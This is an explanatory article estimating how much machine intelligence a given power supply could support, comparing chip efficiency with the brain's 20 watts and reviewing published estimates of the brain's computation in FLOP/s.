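# Energy and compute limits on machine intelligence

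## What an energy limit on intelligence claims

An energy limit on intelligence is an estimate of how much thinking a given supply of power could support. Computers and brains both turn energy into heat as they work. Engineers can measure that energy even where nobody agrees on how to measure thinking, so the estimates start from the power supply. They usually use the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as the reference point.

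People have drawn very different conclusions from this kind of arithmetic. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of everything humanity then consumed, and that computers would take about 120 years to close the gap with the brain. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) is a reply to Krauss. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan 2023) describes contemporary chips as a "significant if not insurmountable barrier" to superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human minds. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell 2023) makes a narrower argument, against a very fast intelligence explosion in which an AI that improves AI climbs from human level to far above it within days. Yet the same 20 watts can also suggest that machine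 intelligence could need little power, since one megawatt would run 50,000 brains.

These conclusions rest on different kinds of physical limit and on different guesses about how much thinking one step of computation yields.

### Power, energy and operations

Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule of energy per second. Available power limits how much thinking can happen at once, while available energy limits the total. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or some 410 kilocalories of food. In its first 32 years it uses about 2×10¹⁰ joules, which a one-megawatt supply delivers in under six hours.

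Both figures depend on what one counts as part of the system. The 20 watts exclude the heart and lungs that supply the brain, and a chip's rating excludes the cooling plant. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) require any comparison of efficiency to state its boundary explicitly and to account for resources prepared elsewhere, such as blank memory.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second, and FLOP/J is the number it performs for each joule. Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP/J. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) do this for Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of that year. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts,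 or 1.4×10¹² FLOP/J.

That figure is for numbers of 16 binary digits. Multiplying numbers with fewer digits takes less energy. Ho and colleagues assume that, in the ideal case, the energy grows with the square of the number of digits, so an operation on 4-digit numbers needs a sixteenth as much. The amount of work in a FLOP therefore depends on the precision, and values of FLOP/J are comparable only at the same precision.

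A better-designed program gets the same result from fewer operations. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new program needs a tenth of the operations the old one did, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware.

### The chain of factors

Every estimate in this family has the same skeleton, whether or not its author writes it down:

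intelligence available = power × operations per joule × intelligence per operation

Multiplying the first two factors gives operations per second. A megawatt used entirely to run H100s, for example, provides about 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The last factor has to convert those operations into thinking.

Cannell gives the most compact version, and he adds a second chain that starts from money:

I = min(I/FLOP × FLOP/joule × joules, I/FLOP × FLOP/dollar × dollars)

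"Joules" is the available energy and "dollars" is the budget. FLOP/joule is the hardware's energy efficiency, and FLOP/dollar is how much computation a dollar buys. I/FLOP is the software's efficiency, or the intelligence it produces per operation. The formula takes the smaller of the two products because a machine needs both electricity and chips, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

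Ho and colleagues put the 2023 price of an H100 at 30,000 dollars. One megawatt runs about 1,430 of them if nothing else draws power, and that many would have cost about 43 million dollars. Power therefore limits a buyer with a one-megawatt connection only if the buyer can spend more than that; otherwise, money is the limit. Five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would have added about 3,000 dollars per chip, a tenth of the purchase price.

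The two chains are linked, though, because energy would still cost money even if chips were free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for at most about 5×10¹⁹ FLOP at the H100's efficiency. A ceiling on FLOP/J is therefore also a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, as long as energy prices don't fall.

Both products include the term I/FLOP, so it does not affect whether power or money runs out first. But the result is proportional to it, so an estimate of I/FLOP that is wrong by a factor of a thousand makes the result wrong by the same factor.

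Cannell defines I as the mutual information between the actions open to an agent now and the observable future states of the world. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent's I is zero if its choice makes no difference to anything later, and high if different choices reliably lead to many different futures. Defined this way, intelligence is the power to steer events, which is the sense that matters to people worried about dangerous AI. This definition doesn't cover consciousness and has little to do with academic ability.

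Cannell's definition is clear enough, but he attaches no number to it and offers the formula only as "something like" the true limit. The formula also makes intelligence proportional to computation, so doubling the joules doubles I. He assumes this convenient relationship without deriving it.

Most authors avoid the problem by counting in brain-equivalents. One brain-equivalent is the cognitive capacity of one human brain running at normal speed. A thousand brain-equivalents could be a thousand ordinary minds or one mind running a thousand times faster, and the count doesn't imply that any of these minds is a genius.

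### Physical limits, practical limits and existence proofs

A physical limit follows from the laws of physics, whatever the design of the computer. The standard example is Landauer's limit, the least heat that a device can release when it irreversibly erases one bit of information, about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Better transistors cannot lower this limit. It applies only to erasure, however, so a computer that erased nothing (a reversible computer) would not be subject to it.

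A practical limit is a ceiling for one class of technology. Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for CMOS, the silicon technology used in almost all processors. They add up the least energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires for one operation, which gives a maximum of about 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. After adjustment for precision, that is roughly 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate excludes reversible circuits, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their own memory, so it is not a limit on computing in general.

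Arguments based on the hardware of their time are even weaker. These include the barrier that Stiefel and Coggan derive from contemporary semiconductors, and Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. Such a figure can be correct and still stop applying when the next generation of hardware arrives.

Engineers have a long record of getting past obstacles that looked fundamental. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives an example from the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. A law of optics, the Abbe diffraction limit, relates the smallest spot of light to its wavelength, and for the lasers in use it seemed to rule out features below about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers went on to make chips of the 22-nanometre generation with the same lasers. The law was correct, but the stencil did not have to look like the pattern it prints, as had been assumed. Engineers distorted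 the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. Markov also gives examples of excessive optimism, such as an industry roadmap that forecast speeds of 10 gigahertz for a generation of processors that ran at 3 to 4.

The brain supports a different sort of claim. It runs on about 20 watts, so physics must allow that efficiency. Sandberg calls the brain's energy use "merely a proof of existence" and thinks far more or far less efficient systems could do the same mental work. One of his examples is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Neurons could perhaps sort quickly if wired for it, but human thought handles the list at a higher and much more redundant level. Evolution also had to build with living cells, in an organism that constructs itself from the inside, but engineers have neither restriction.

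None of this proves that a machine will beat the brain at everything brains do. Sorting is a narrow task, and the existence proof covers only systems made of neurons, which leaves open whether silicon can do as well.

### When the brain's efficiency gives an upper bound

Suppose that an author takes a power budget P and multiplies it by the brain's efficiency, the cognitive work that a brain does per joule. Call that efficiency e(brain), and call the best efficiency that any possible system could reach e(max). Since the brain is itself a possible system,

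e(max) ≥ e(brain), and so P × e(max) ≥ P × e(brain).

The product P × e(brain) is therefore a lower bound on what the budget could support in principle. It is also an upper bound only if e(max) equals e(brain), meaning that no system can be more efficient than the brain. The brain's 20-watt power use cannot establish this, because it is a fact about only one system.

The product also does not bound what a particular machine will do, because the machine may be more or less efficient than the brain. A megawatt supports 50,000 brain-equivalents at the brain's efficiency, but 500 at a hundredth of that efficiency and five million at a hundred times it.

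To claim the upper bound, an author must argue separately that the brain is hard to beat. Cannell does so in an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, which compares the brain with the practical limit for conventional, irreversible computers. He accepts that the brain may be orders of magnitude away from what reversible computing could allow in theory. In his later post, he says that a car isn't a bad vehicle just because it is far slower than light. He judges engineering by the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without giving up something in another, such as speed, size or reliability.

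That is a reasonable way to judge a design, but it is a more modest claim than a physical limit. A machine that is bigger or slower than the brain may be able to use less energy and still be on the same frontier.

### Narrow and wide uncertainties

Power is the least uncertain factor in the chain. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) puts the error of software-based power readings at 10 to 15 per cent. Figures used for the brain's power range from 10 to 20 watts.

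Operations per joule are also known fairly well for an existing chip, at least as a peak rating. They are less certain for future chips. Ho and colleagues give their estimate of the CMOS ceiling a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of five in each direction.

Intelligence per operation is far harder to estimate. The estimates of the brain's computation that Sandberg collects run from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, although he chose the top of that range to be safe. The brain does the same thinking whichever estimate is right, so estimates of its intelligence per operation also span a factor of a trillion. Krauss's energy estimate reaches terawatts because of the value it implies for intelligence per operation. At the average energy per operation of the computers then in use, his figure implies a brain that performs 4×10²⁰ operations per second, which is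 higher than most estimates. Sandberg remarks that assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure the factor directly. They ran about a million queries on more than twenty language models small enough to fit on a personal computer, and divided accuracy by power. Between 2023 and 2025 this ratio rose 5.3-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. When they divided by energy instead, the gain was 18-fold, because newer hardware also finishes sooner, which reduces the energy used per query but not the power.

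The numbers are useful, but "intelligence" here means the share of queries that a small model answers at least as well as a large one. That share rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. Because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, even a machine that outthought all of humanity could raise the score by a further factor of only 1.4 against the same comparison model.

Theorists have looked for something more general. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) derives lower bounds on the energy use of intelligent algorithms from the irreversible steps they take. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures, the structure a system learns about its environment per joule and the control it gains over that environment per joule. The measure of control closely resembles Cannell's I. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that the resulting numbers are "benchmark-relative rather than universal", meaning that they apply to a stated task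 under stated conventions and can't be extended to thinking in general.

These estimates multiply several factors, and the most uncertain factor dominates the overall uncertainty, so measuring power more accurately would barely improve them. Dividing the available watts by the brain's 20 watts gives a limit in brain equivalents without requiring figures for operations per joule or intelligence per operation. But it does so by assuming that the machine matches the brain on those two factors taken together, and that assumption carries all of the uncertainty about them.

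## What one megawatt buys at the brain's efficiency

One megawatt divided by the brain's 20 watts is 50,000:

1,000,000 W ÷ 20 W per brain-equivalent = 50,000 brain-equivalents

Running a megawatt for an hour uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs 100 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) points out that the same energy would power one brain for about six years, which is roughly 50,000 hours. A machine that used energy as efficiently as a brain could therefore think for about 50,000 hours on 100 dollars of electricity.

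This estimate has no single standard source, but the clearest version is in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a June 2024 podcast interview with an independent researcher who studies how advanced AI could change the economy. Shulman starts from the roughly 2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of that would give each of 8 billion people between 1.25 and 2.5 megawatts, which he rounds to one megawatt. He divides this by the 20 watts a brain uses and gets 50,000 brain-equivalents per person. He assumes computers at least as efficient as biology, arguing that brains show such efficiency is possible.

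*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates brain-equivalents per megawatt less directly, from the hardware's operations per joule and the brain's operations per second. Its central values give about 100 brain-equivalents per megawatt, because they make the brain 500 times as efficient as present chips. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* starts from the stock of computers instead of a power supply, and assumes that software could use them about as efficiently as a brain uses its own hardware. Both estimates depend on the brain's computing power, which is widely disputed.

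### Ten watts or a hundred

The 20-watt figure is a round number, and some estimates are lower. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, used 10 watts in *Brain limits*, an early attempt to work out the brain's computing power from its energy use. *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015) gives 12.6 watts as the probable value. A megawatt supports 100,000 brain-equivalents at 10 watts each, or about 79,000 at 12.6 watts.

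A lower figure for the brain's power use raises the estimate for the machine, because the calculation assumes the machine is as efficient as the brain. If the brain runs on 10 watts rather than 20, the estimate doubles, but engineers would have to make hardware twice as efficient to reach it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggests that the body's power use should perhaps count too, since a brain cannot work without a body. The brain takes about 20 per cent of the body's power, so a whole adult uses about 100 watts. At that rate, a megawatt supports 10,000 people. Shulman instead uses the 100-watt figure to estimate how many human-sized robots the same power could run.

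The human body's 100 watts, five times the power of its brain, seems too high a figure for a computer that does only the brain's work. The computer's nearest equivalent to a body is the equipment that cools it and converts its power. Sharma assumes that a typical data centre uses about 1.3 times the power of its computers alone. At that ratio, each 20-watt brain-equivalent needs 26 watts, so a megawatt measured at the electricity meter would run about 38,000 of them.

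All these variants stay within a factor of ten of one another, so the brain's wattage remains a minor uncertainty.

### Hours of work

A brain-equivalent measures a rate of thinking, so its yearly output depends on how many hours it runs. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A machine could run for all 8,760, or 4.38 times as many. Running continuously, 50,000 brain-equivalents would total 438 million hours a year, as many as 219,000 full-time employees work.

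This adjustment makes the machine more efficient than the brain. A brain draws power day and night, and concentrating hard raises its local consumption by less than 10 per cent, according to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*. It uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, or 88 watt-hours for each of its 2,000 working hours. The machine in this comparison uses 20. The gain is real if sleep and leisure serve only the needs of a living body. If sleep also does part of the brain's mental work, such as sorting memories, a machine that worked in a similar way might need some downtime too.

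Shulman values the labour at 100 dollars an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed. At that rate, the 8,760 hours in a year come to 876,000 dollars. He rounds this to a million and values the output of 50,000 brain-equivalents at more than 50 billion dollars a year, though without the rounding it is about 44 billion. Electricity for the whole megawatt would cost 876,000 dollars a year, the same as the wage of one such worker.

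The 44 billion dollars is based on today's wages, as Shulman says. Nobody could sell that much skilled work for every person on Earth at those wages, because the extra supply would push the price down. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the machines. But it does show that electricity would be a trivial expense for a machine as efficient as a brain.

The value of the work also depends on whose brain is taken as the standard. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* observed that John von Neumann, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, did far more with his brain than most people do without using much more energy. Software is easy to copy, so the owner of a megawatt would run 50,000 copies of the best available mind rather than a sample of average ones. Shulman makes the same assumption by starting with the most skilled people.

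### From one megawatt to the world

The number of brain-equivalents grows in proportion to the power supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. At the brain's efficiency, that much power would support 47 million brain-equivalents.

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of energy in 2024, a figure Sharma takes from the International Energy Agency, and about 485 in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of 47 gigawatts for 2024 and 55 gigawatts for 2025.

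The counts below are arithmetic, not measurements of any machine.

| Power supply | At 10 W each | At 20 W each | At 100 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Colossus 2, 946 megawatts | 95 million | 47 million | 9.5 million |
| All data centres in 2024, 47 gigawatts | 4.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 470 million |
| All data centres in 2025, 55 gigawatts | 5.5 billion | 2.8 billion | 550 million |
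| All human energy use, 20 terawatts | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 200 billion |

The world's 8.1 billion human brains together draw about 160 gigawatts. That is about three times what data centres drew in 2025, and less than 1 per cent of humanity's total energy use.

Sharma guesses that AI accounted for 5 to 30 per cent of the world's data-centre computing in 2024. After subtracting the power used for cooling, that leaves 1.8 to 11 gigawatts for AI, or 90 to 540 million brain-equivalents at 20 watts each. The sixfold uncertainty in AI's share affects this estimate more than the choice between a 10-watt and a 20-watt brain, which changes it by a factor of two.

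### Many minds, a faster mind or a larger one

Instead of 50,000 separate minds, the same capacity could go into one mind that thinks 50,000 times as fast as a person, or into one with 50,000 times as much machinery. If the energy cost of a unit of thinking were the same in every arrangement, any mixture would be affordable as long as

number of minds × speed of each × size of each = 50,000

where speed and size are multiples of the human brain's. Fifty minds, each ten times larger and a hundred times faster, would fit. So would 50 million small models that each need a thousandth of a brain's computation, which Shulman expects to be enough for some tasks.

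The options resemble the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book, summarises them. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, a speed superintelligence does what a person does but faster, and a quality superintelligence does things that people in practice can't do at all. A larger mind is the closest match to a quality superintelligence, but the match is loose because the extra machinery might add little or no new ability.

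### What copies assume

The brain's example best supports using the megawatt to run many copies. Billions of brains already run side by side on 20 watts each, so 50,000 brain-equivalents at normal speed need no parts faster than neurons and no connections longer than those inside a head.

The work, however, has to divide into parts. *Superintelligence 5* takes the case of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds it in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the general limit. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

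1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1 per cent of the job must be done in sequence, 50,000 workers can do it about 100 times faster than one worker. Adding a million more would hardly change that. The formula ignores communication between workers, which reduces the speed-up further.

The reading-group notes therefore suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The main exception they consider is that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, though they add that a single fast mind could also vary its approach from one hour to the next. Work that depends on the outside world is another exception. Fifty thousand copies can hold 50,000 conversations or watch 50,000 experiments at once, while a single fast mind would spend most of a conversation waiting for the other person to finish speaking.

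Present hardware also favors running many copies of a model over running one. Shulman estimates that an H100 chip performs about as many operations per second as a brain but has less memory. Holding one very large model may take 1,000 of these chips, which together can run it thousands of times as often as a brain could. Developers use the spare computing capacity to run the model on many inputs, so the same stored knowledge serves many tasks. Running a single copy would waste most of that capacity, and running many in parallel takes little extra memory.

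### What speed assumes

At 50,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes ten and a half minutes, and a 40-year career takes seven hours. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints Bostrom's description of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds, write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The teacup estimate is slightly too long, because a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to that mind. At 50,000 times human speed, the fall would seem to last more than six hours.

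Transistors seem fast enough for this. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand switching steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. At a billion steps a second, a machine that was 50,000 times faster would have time for 200 steps per firing. This comparison leaves out energy, so a computer could be fast enough to think at that speed and still need far more than a megawatt.

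Faster circuits usually use more energy per operation. A chip loses energy whenever it charges and discharges its wires and gates, and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. Switching faster generally takes a higher voltage. In the simplest case, where speed is proportional to voltage, doubling the speed quadruples the energy per operation and multiplies the power by eight. The same power could run eight copies at the original speed, which together would do four times as much work as the one fast machine.

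To reach 50,000 times human speed, engineers would probably use circuits that are already fast and have each one do the work of many neurons in turn, rather than raise the voltage. The machine would then have to match the brain's energy per operation while running far faster than neurons do. The brain shows that one megawatt can run 50,000 minds at human speed, but because its parts are slow, it doesn't show that the same power can run one mind 50,000 times faster.

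Heat is also a problem. Sandberg notes that cooling a 20-watt brain is already fairly difficult, with 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood flowing through it each minute. Cooling a megawatt in the same space would take 50,000 times the flow, or about 40,000 litres a minute, if the liquid warmed by the same amount. Engineers can let the coolant get hotter than blood, but they would probably also have to spread the machine out, which would lengthen its signal paths.

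### What size assumes

No signal can travel faster than light, so a wider machine takes longer to get a message from one side to the other. *Superintelligence 5* puts the advantage of electronic signals over nerve signals at about two million. A machine as wide as a brain could therefore think up to two million times faster than a person before its signals lagged behind its thoughts more than a brain's do. If the machine is wider, the maximum falls in proportion:

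speed-up × width in brain widths ≤ 2,000,000

At 50,000 times human speed, the machine can be up to 40 brain widths across, or about 6 metres if a brain is 15 centimetres wide. At human speed, it could be 300 kilometres across. These are best cases, because switches and memory also add delays. A design whose distant parts exchanged messages less often than the brain's could be wider.

A mind with 50,000 times the brain's machinery, packed as densely as the brain, would have 50,000 times the volume and about 37 times the width, or about five and a half metres. Electronic signals would cross it more than fast enough for it to run at human speed. Nerve signals would take 37 times as long to cross it as they take to cross a brain, which is one reason a biological brain could not simply grow to this size and keep its speed.

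For an electronic mind this large, the energy cost of the connections could be a bigger obstacle than the delay. *Brain Efficiency* argues that wiring tends to dominate the energy cost of a computer once its components are packed densely, and Sharma cites an estimate that about 95 per cent of the brain's energy goes on communication. Suppose, pessimistically, that every connection lengthens along with the machine and that the cost of a signal grows with the distance it travels. A mind s times the size of a brain would then need about

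20 × s × (0.05 + 0.95 × s^(1/3)) watts

On that assumption, a megawatt supports a mind only about 3,500 times the size of a brain, rather than 50,000 times. The actual reduction depends on how many connections have to be long. It would be small for a mind that did most of its processing among neighbouring parts, but a mind that relied more on such local processing would increasingly resemble a collection of separate minds.

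## How much computation the brain does on 20 watts

A megawatt supports 50,000 brain-equivalents only if machines match the brain's efficiency. Calculating how many a megawatt of actual chips would support requires knowing the brain's computing power in the units used for chips. Nobody can measure this directly, because neuroscientists don't know which physical events in the brain count as steps of a computation. Researchers instead estimate it from the energy of nerve signals, the number of signals, or the computing power used by programs that do the same work as a piece of the brain.

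Most estimates of the brain's computation start from the same basic model. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called an axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

### The energy of one nerve signal

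In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) divided the brain's power by the energy of one small step of a nerve signal. He estimated the brain's total power at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of the energy isn't used for useful computation.

Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. With each jump, a stretch of the fibre discharges and recharges like a capacitor. Merkle estimated its capacitance at 9×10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, which gives

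½ × 9×10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules per one-millimetre step

10 W ÷ 5×10⁻¹⁵ J = 2×10¹⁵ steps per second

He then estimated how many synapses a signal crosses per millimetre. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse adds a delay of about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain. This gives one synapse per millimetre, and therefore about 2×10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

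This conversion is the weakest step. It is based on a signal travelling along a single path, but axons branch, so one spike can reach thousands of synapses. On the other hand, Merkle's energy figure is for small, well-insulated fibres, and larger or uninsulated ones use more.

He checked the result in two other ways. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 spikes per second gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. Estimating the work done by the retina and scaling it up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He settled on 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

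### Where the 20 watts go

Merkle's method depends on how much of the brain's power goes into signals. Sandberg reports a breakdown by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, in which keeping neurons electrically charged so they can fire takes 28 per cent of the brain's energy. Keeping glia, the brain's other main type of cell, charged takes 10 per cent. Spikes take 13 per cent. Releasing and recycling chemicals at synapses and moving calcium together take only about 1 per cent. Much of the remainder keeps the cells alive.

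Thirteen per cent of 20 watts is 2.6 watts, about a quarter of the power Merkle assumed. At 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules per step, that reduces his result to about 5×10¹⁴ steps per second.

The energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. Sandberg calculates that an average above 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally uses. Merkle assumed 10 spikes per second in his cross-check, so the top of his range, 10¹⁶, is probably too high.

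Other breakdowns are quite different. Sandberg also describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, based on 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike and 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic transmission. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second and 10¹⁵ synapses each receive one signal in that time, spikes and synaptic transmissions each use 10 watts in total. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) attributes even more to the synapses, usually over half of the energy used by the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and often close to 90 per cent. Some of the disagreement is probably due to how the energy is counted. A spike sets ions moving at every synapse it reaches, and the energy used to pump them back can be counted towards either the spike or the synapse.

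According to the 2012 paper, the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per synapse per second. Each molecule supplies about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If synapses throughout the brain used ATP at this rate, 10¹⁵ of them would need 16 to 28 watts, roughly the brain's entire supply or more. The brain is therefore more likely to have a few hundred trillion synapses.

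Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for sending signals over long distances. A broader definition of computation would narrow the gap. But if these figures are even roughly right, dividing the brain's 20 watts by the energy of one computing step greatly overstates the number of steps per second.

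Computers also use a lot of energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. Comparing brains and machines in FLOP/s therefore leaves out data movement, which may use more energy than computation in both.

### Counting signals between neurons

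*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to express the brain's abilities in FLOP/s. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software and enough memory, using four methods he calls mechanistic, functional, limit and communication.

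The mechanistic method, which he trusts most, estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his own summary, sets out the arithmetic. He assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

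In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's charge, which takes one FLOP. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith allows another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether each neuron fires, which over 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of the per-neuron range roughly covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane and needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. A simpler model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reproduces much of the same firing behaviour with about a hundredth of the computation.

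Learning is a bigger uncertainty, because nobody knows how complicated the changes at synapses are. Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers it, partly because many of those changes are slow. He expects glia and the brain's slower chemical signals to add little. There are about as many glia as neurons, so even if each needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would only about double.

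### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method is to find a program that does the job of some part of the brain, then scale up the computation it uses to the size of the whole brain. The retina is a natural choice because scientists understand it fairly well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. That gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

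Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to changes in light and anticipates where moving objects will go. Neural networks trained to predict its output more fully need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, since nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the program would have to be to classify images as reliably as a person. His guesses give a range of 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up" and says the share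 may not even be a meaningful quantity.

### What the energy supply could allow at most

The limit method returns to the 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Twenty watts therefore allow at most 7×10²¹ erasures per second. (Sandberg's figure of 1.6×10²² is more than twice as high because he uses too small a value for the limit.)

An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running at body temperature on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ of these per second. If it used present multiplier designs, which erase about 500 bits per multiplication, the maximum would be about 10¹⁹ per second.

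These limits apply to a computer that performs ordinary FLOPs, but the brain may work differently. In principle, it could use steps that erase almost no information but take many FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith compares this to learning how much mortar went into an old bridge. If the bridge is brick, the amount of mortar limits how many bricks it contains, but if it's steel, we can't infer much from the mortar about how many bricks a replacement would need.

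He still thinks a need for more than 7×10²¹ FLOP/s very unlikely, mainly because the brain's parts aren't nearly energy-efficient enough to compute at that rate. One spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit. Several of the experts he consulted found this kind of argument convincing, but it rests on what is known about neurons and hardly depends on Landauer's limit.

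Sandberg asks how much information the brain's activity destroys. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow over time, so an observer who knows the state only to a fixed precision gradually loses track of it. Monteforte and Wolf measured this loss in a simple model of a neural network and found about one bit per spike. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses about 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate would take only 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts at Landauer's limit.

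On this view, each spike is roughly one irreversible yes-or-no decision. A neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it spikes, so the brain could perform more than 10¹¹ operations per second. Sandberg himself calls the resulting energy bound very weak, and it would apply only to a machine that copied the brain's activity at the level of neurons.

### Comparing communication

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. Engineers measure this in computers with TEPS, or traversed edges per second. The benchmark has a computer search a large random network and counts how many links it follows each second. In the brain, the nearest equivalent is a spike crossing a synapse. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore multiplies the number of synapses by their average firing rate:

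1.8–3.2×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS

The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the benchmark. The top supercomputer in the 2014 rankings reached 2.3×10¹³ traversed edges per second (TEPS), just above the low end of the range estimated for the brain.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio between the two in eight leading supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But designers choose a supercomputer's ratio for their own purposes, and there is no reason to expect the brain to have evolved the same one.

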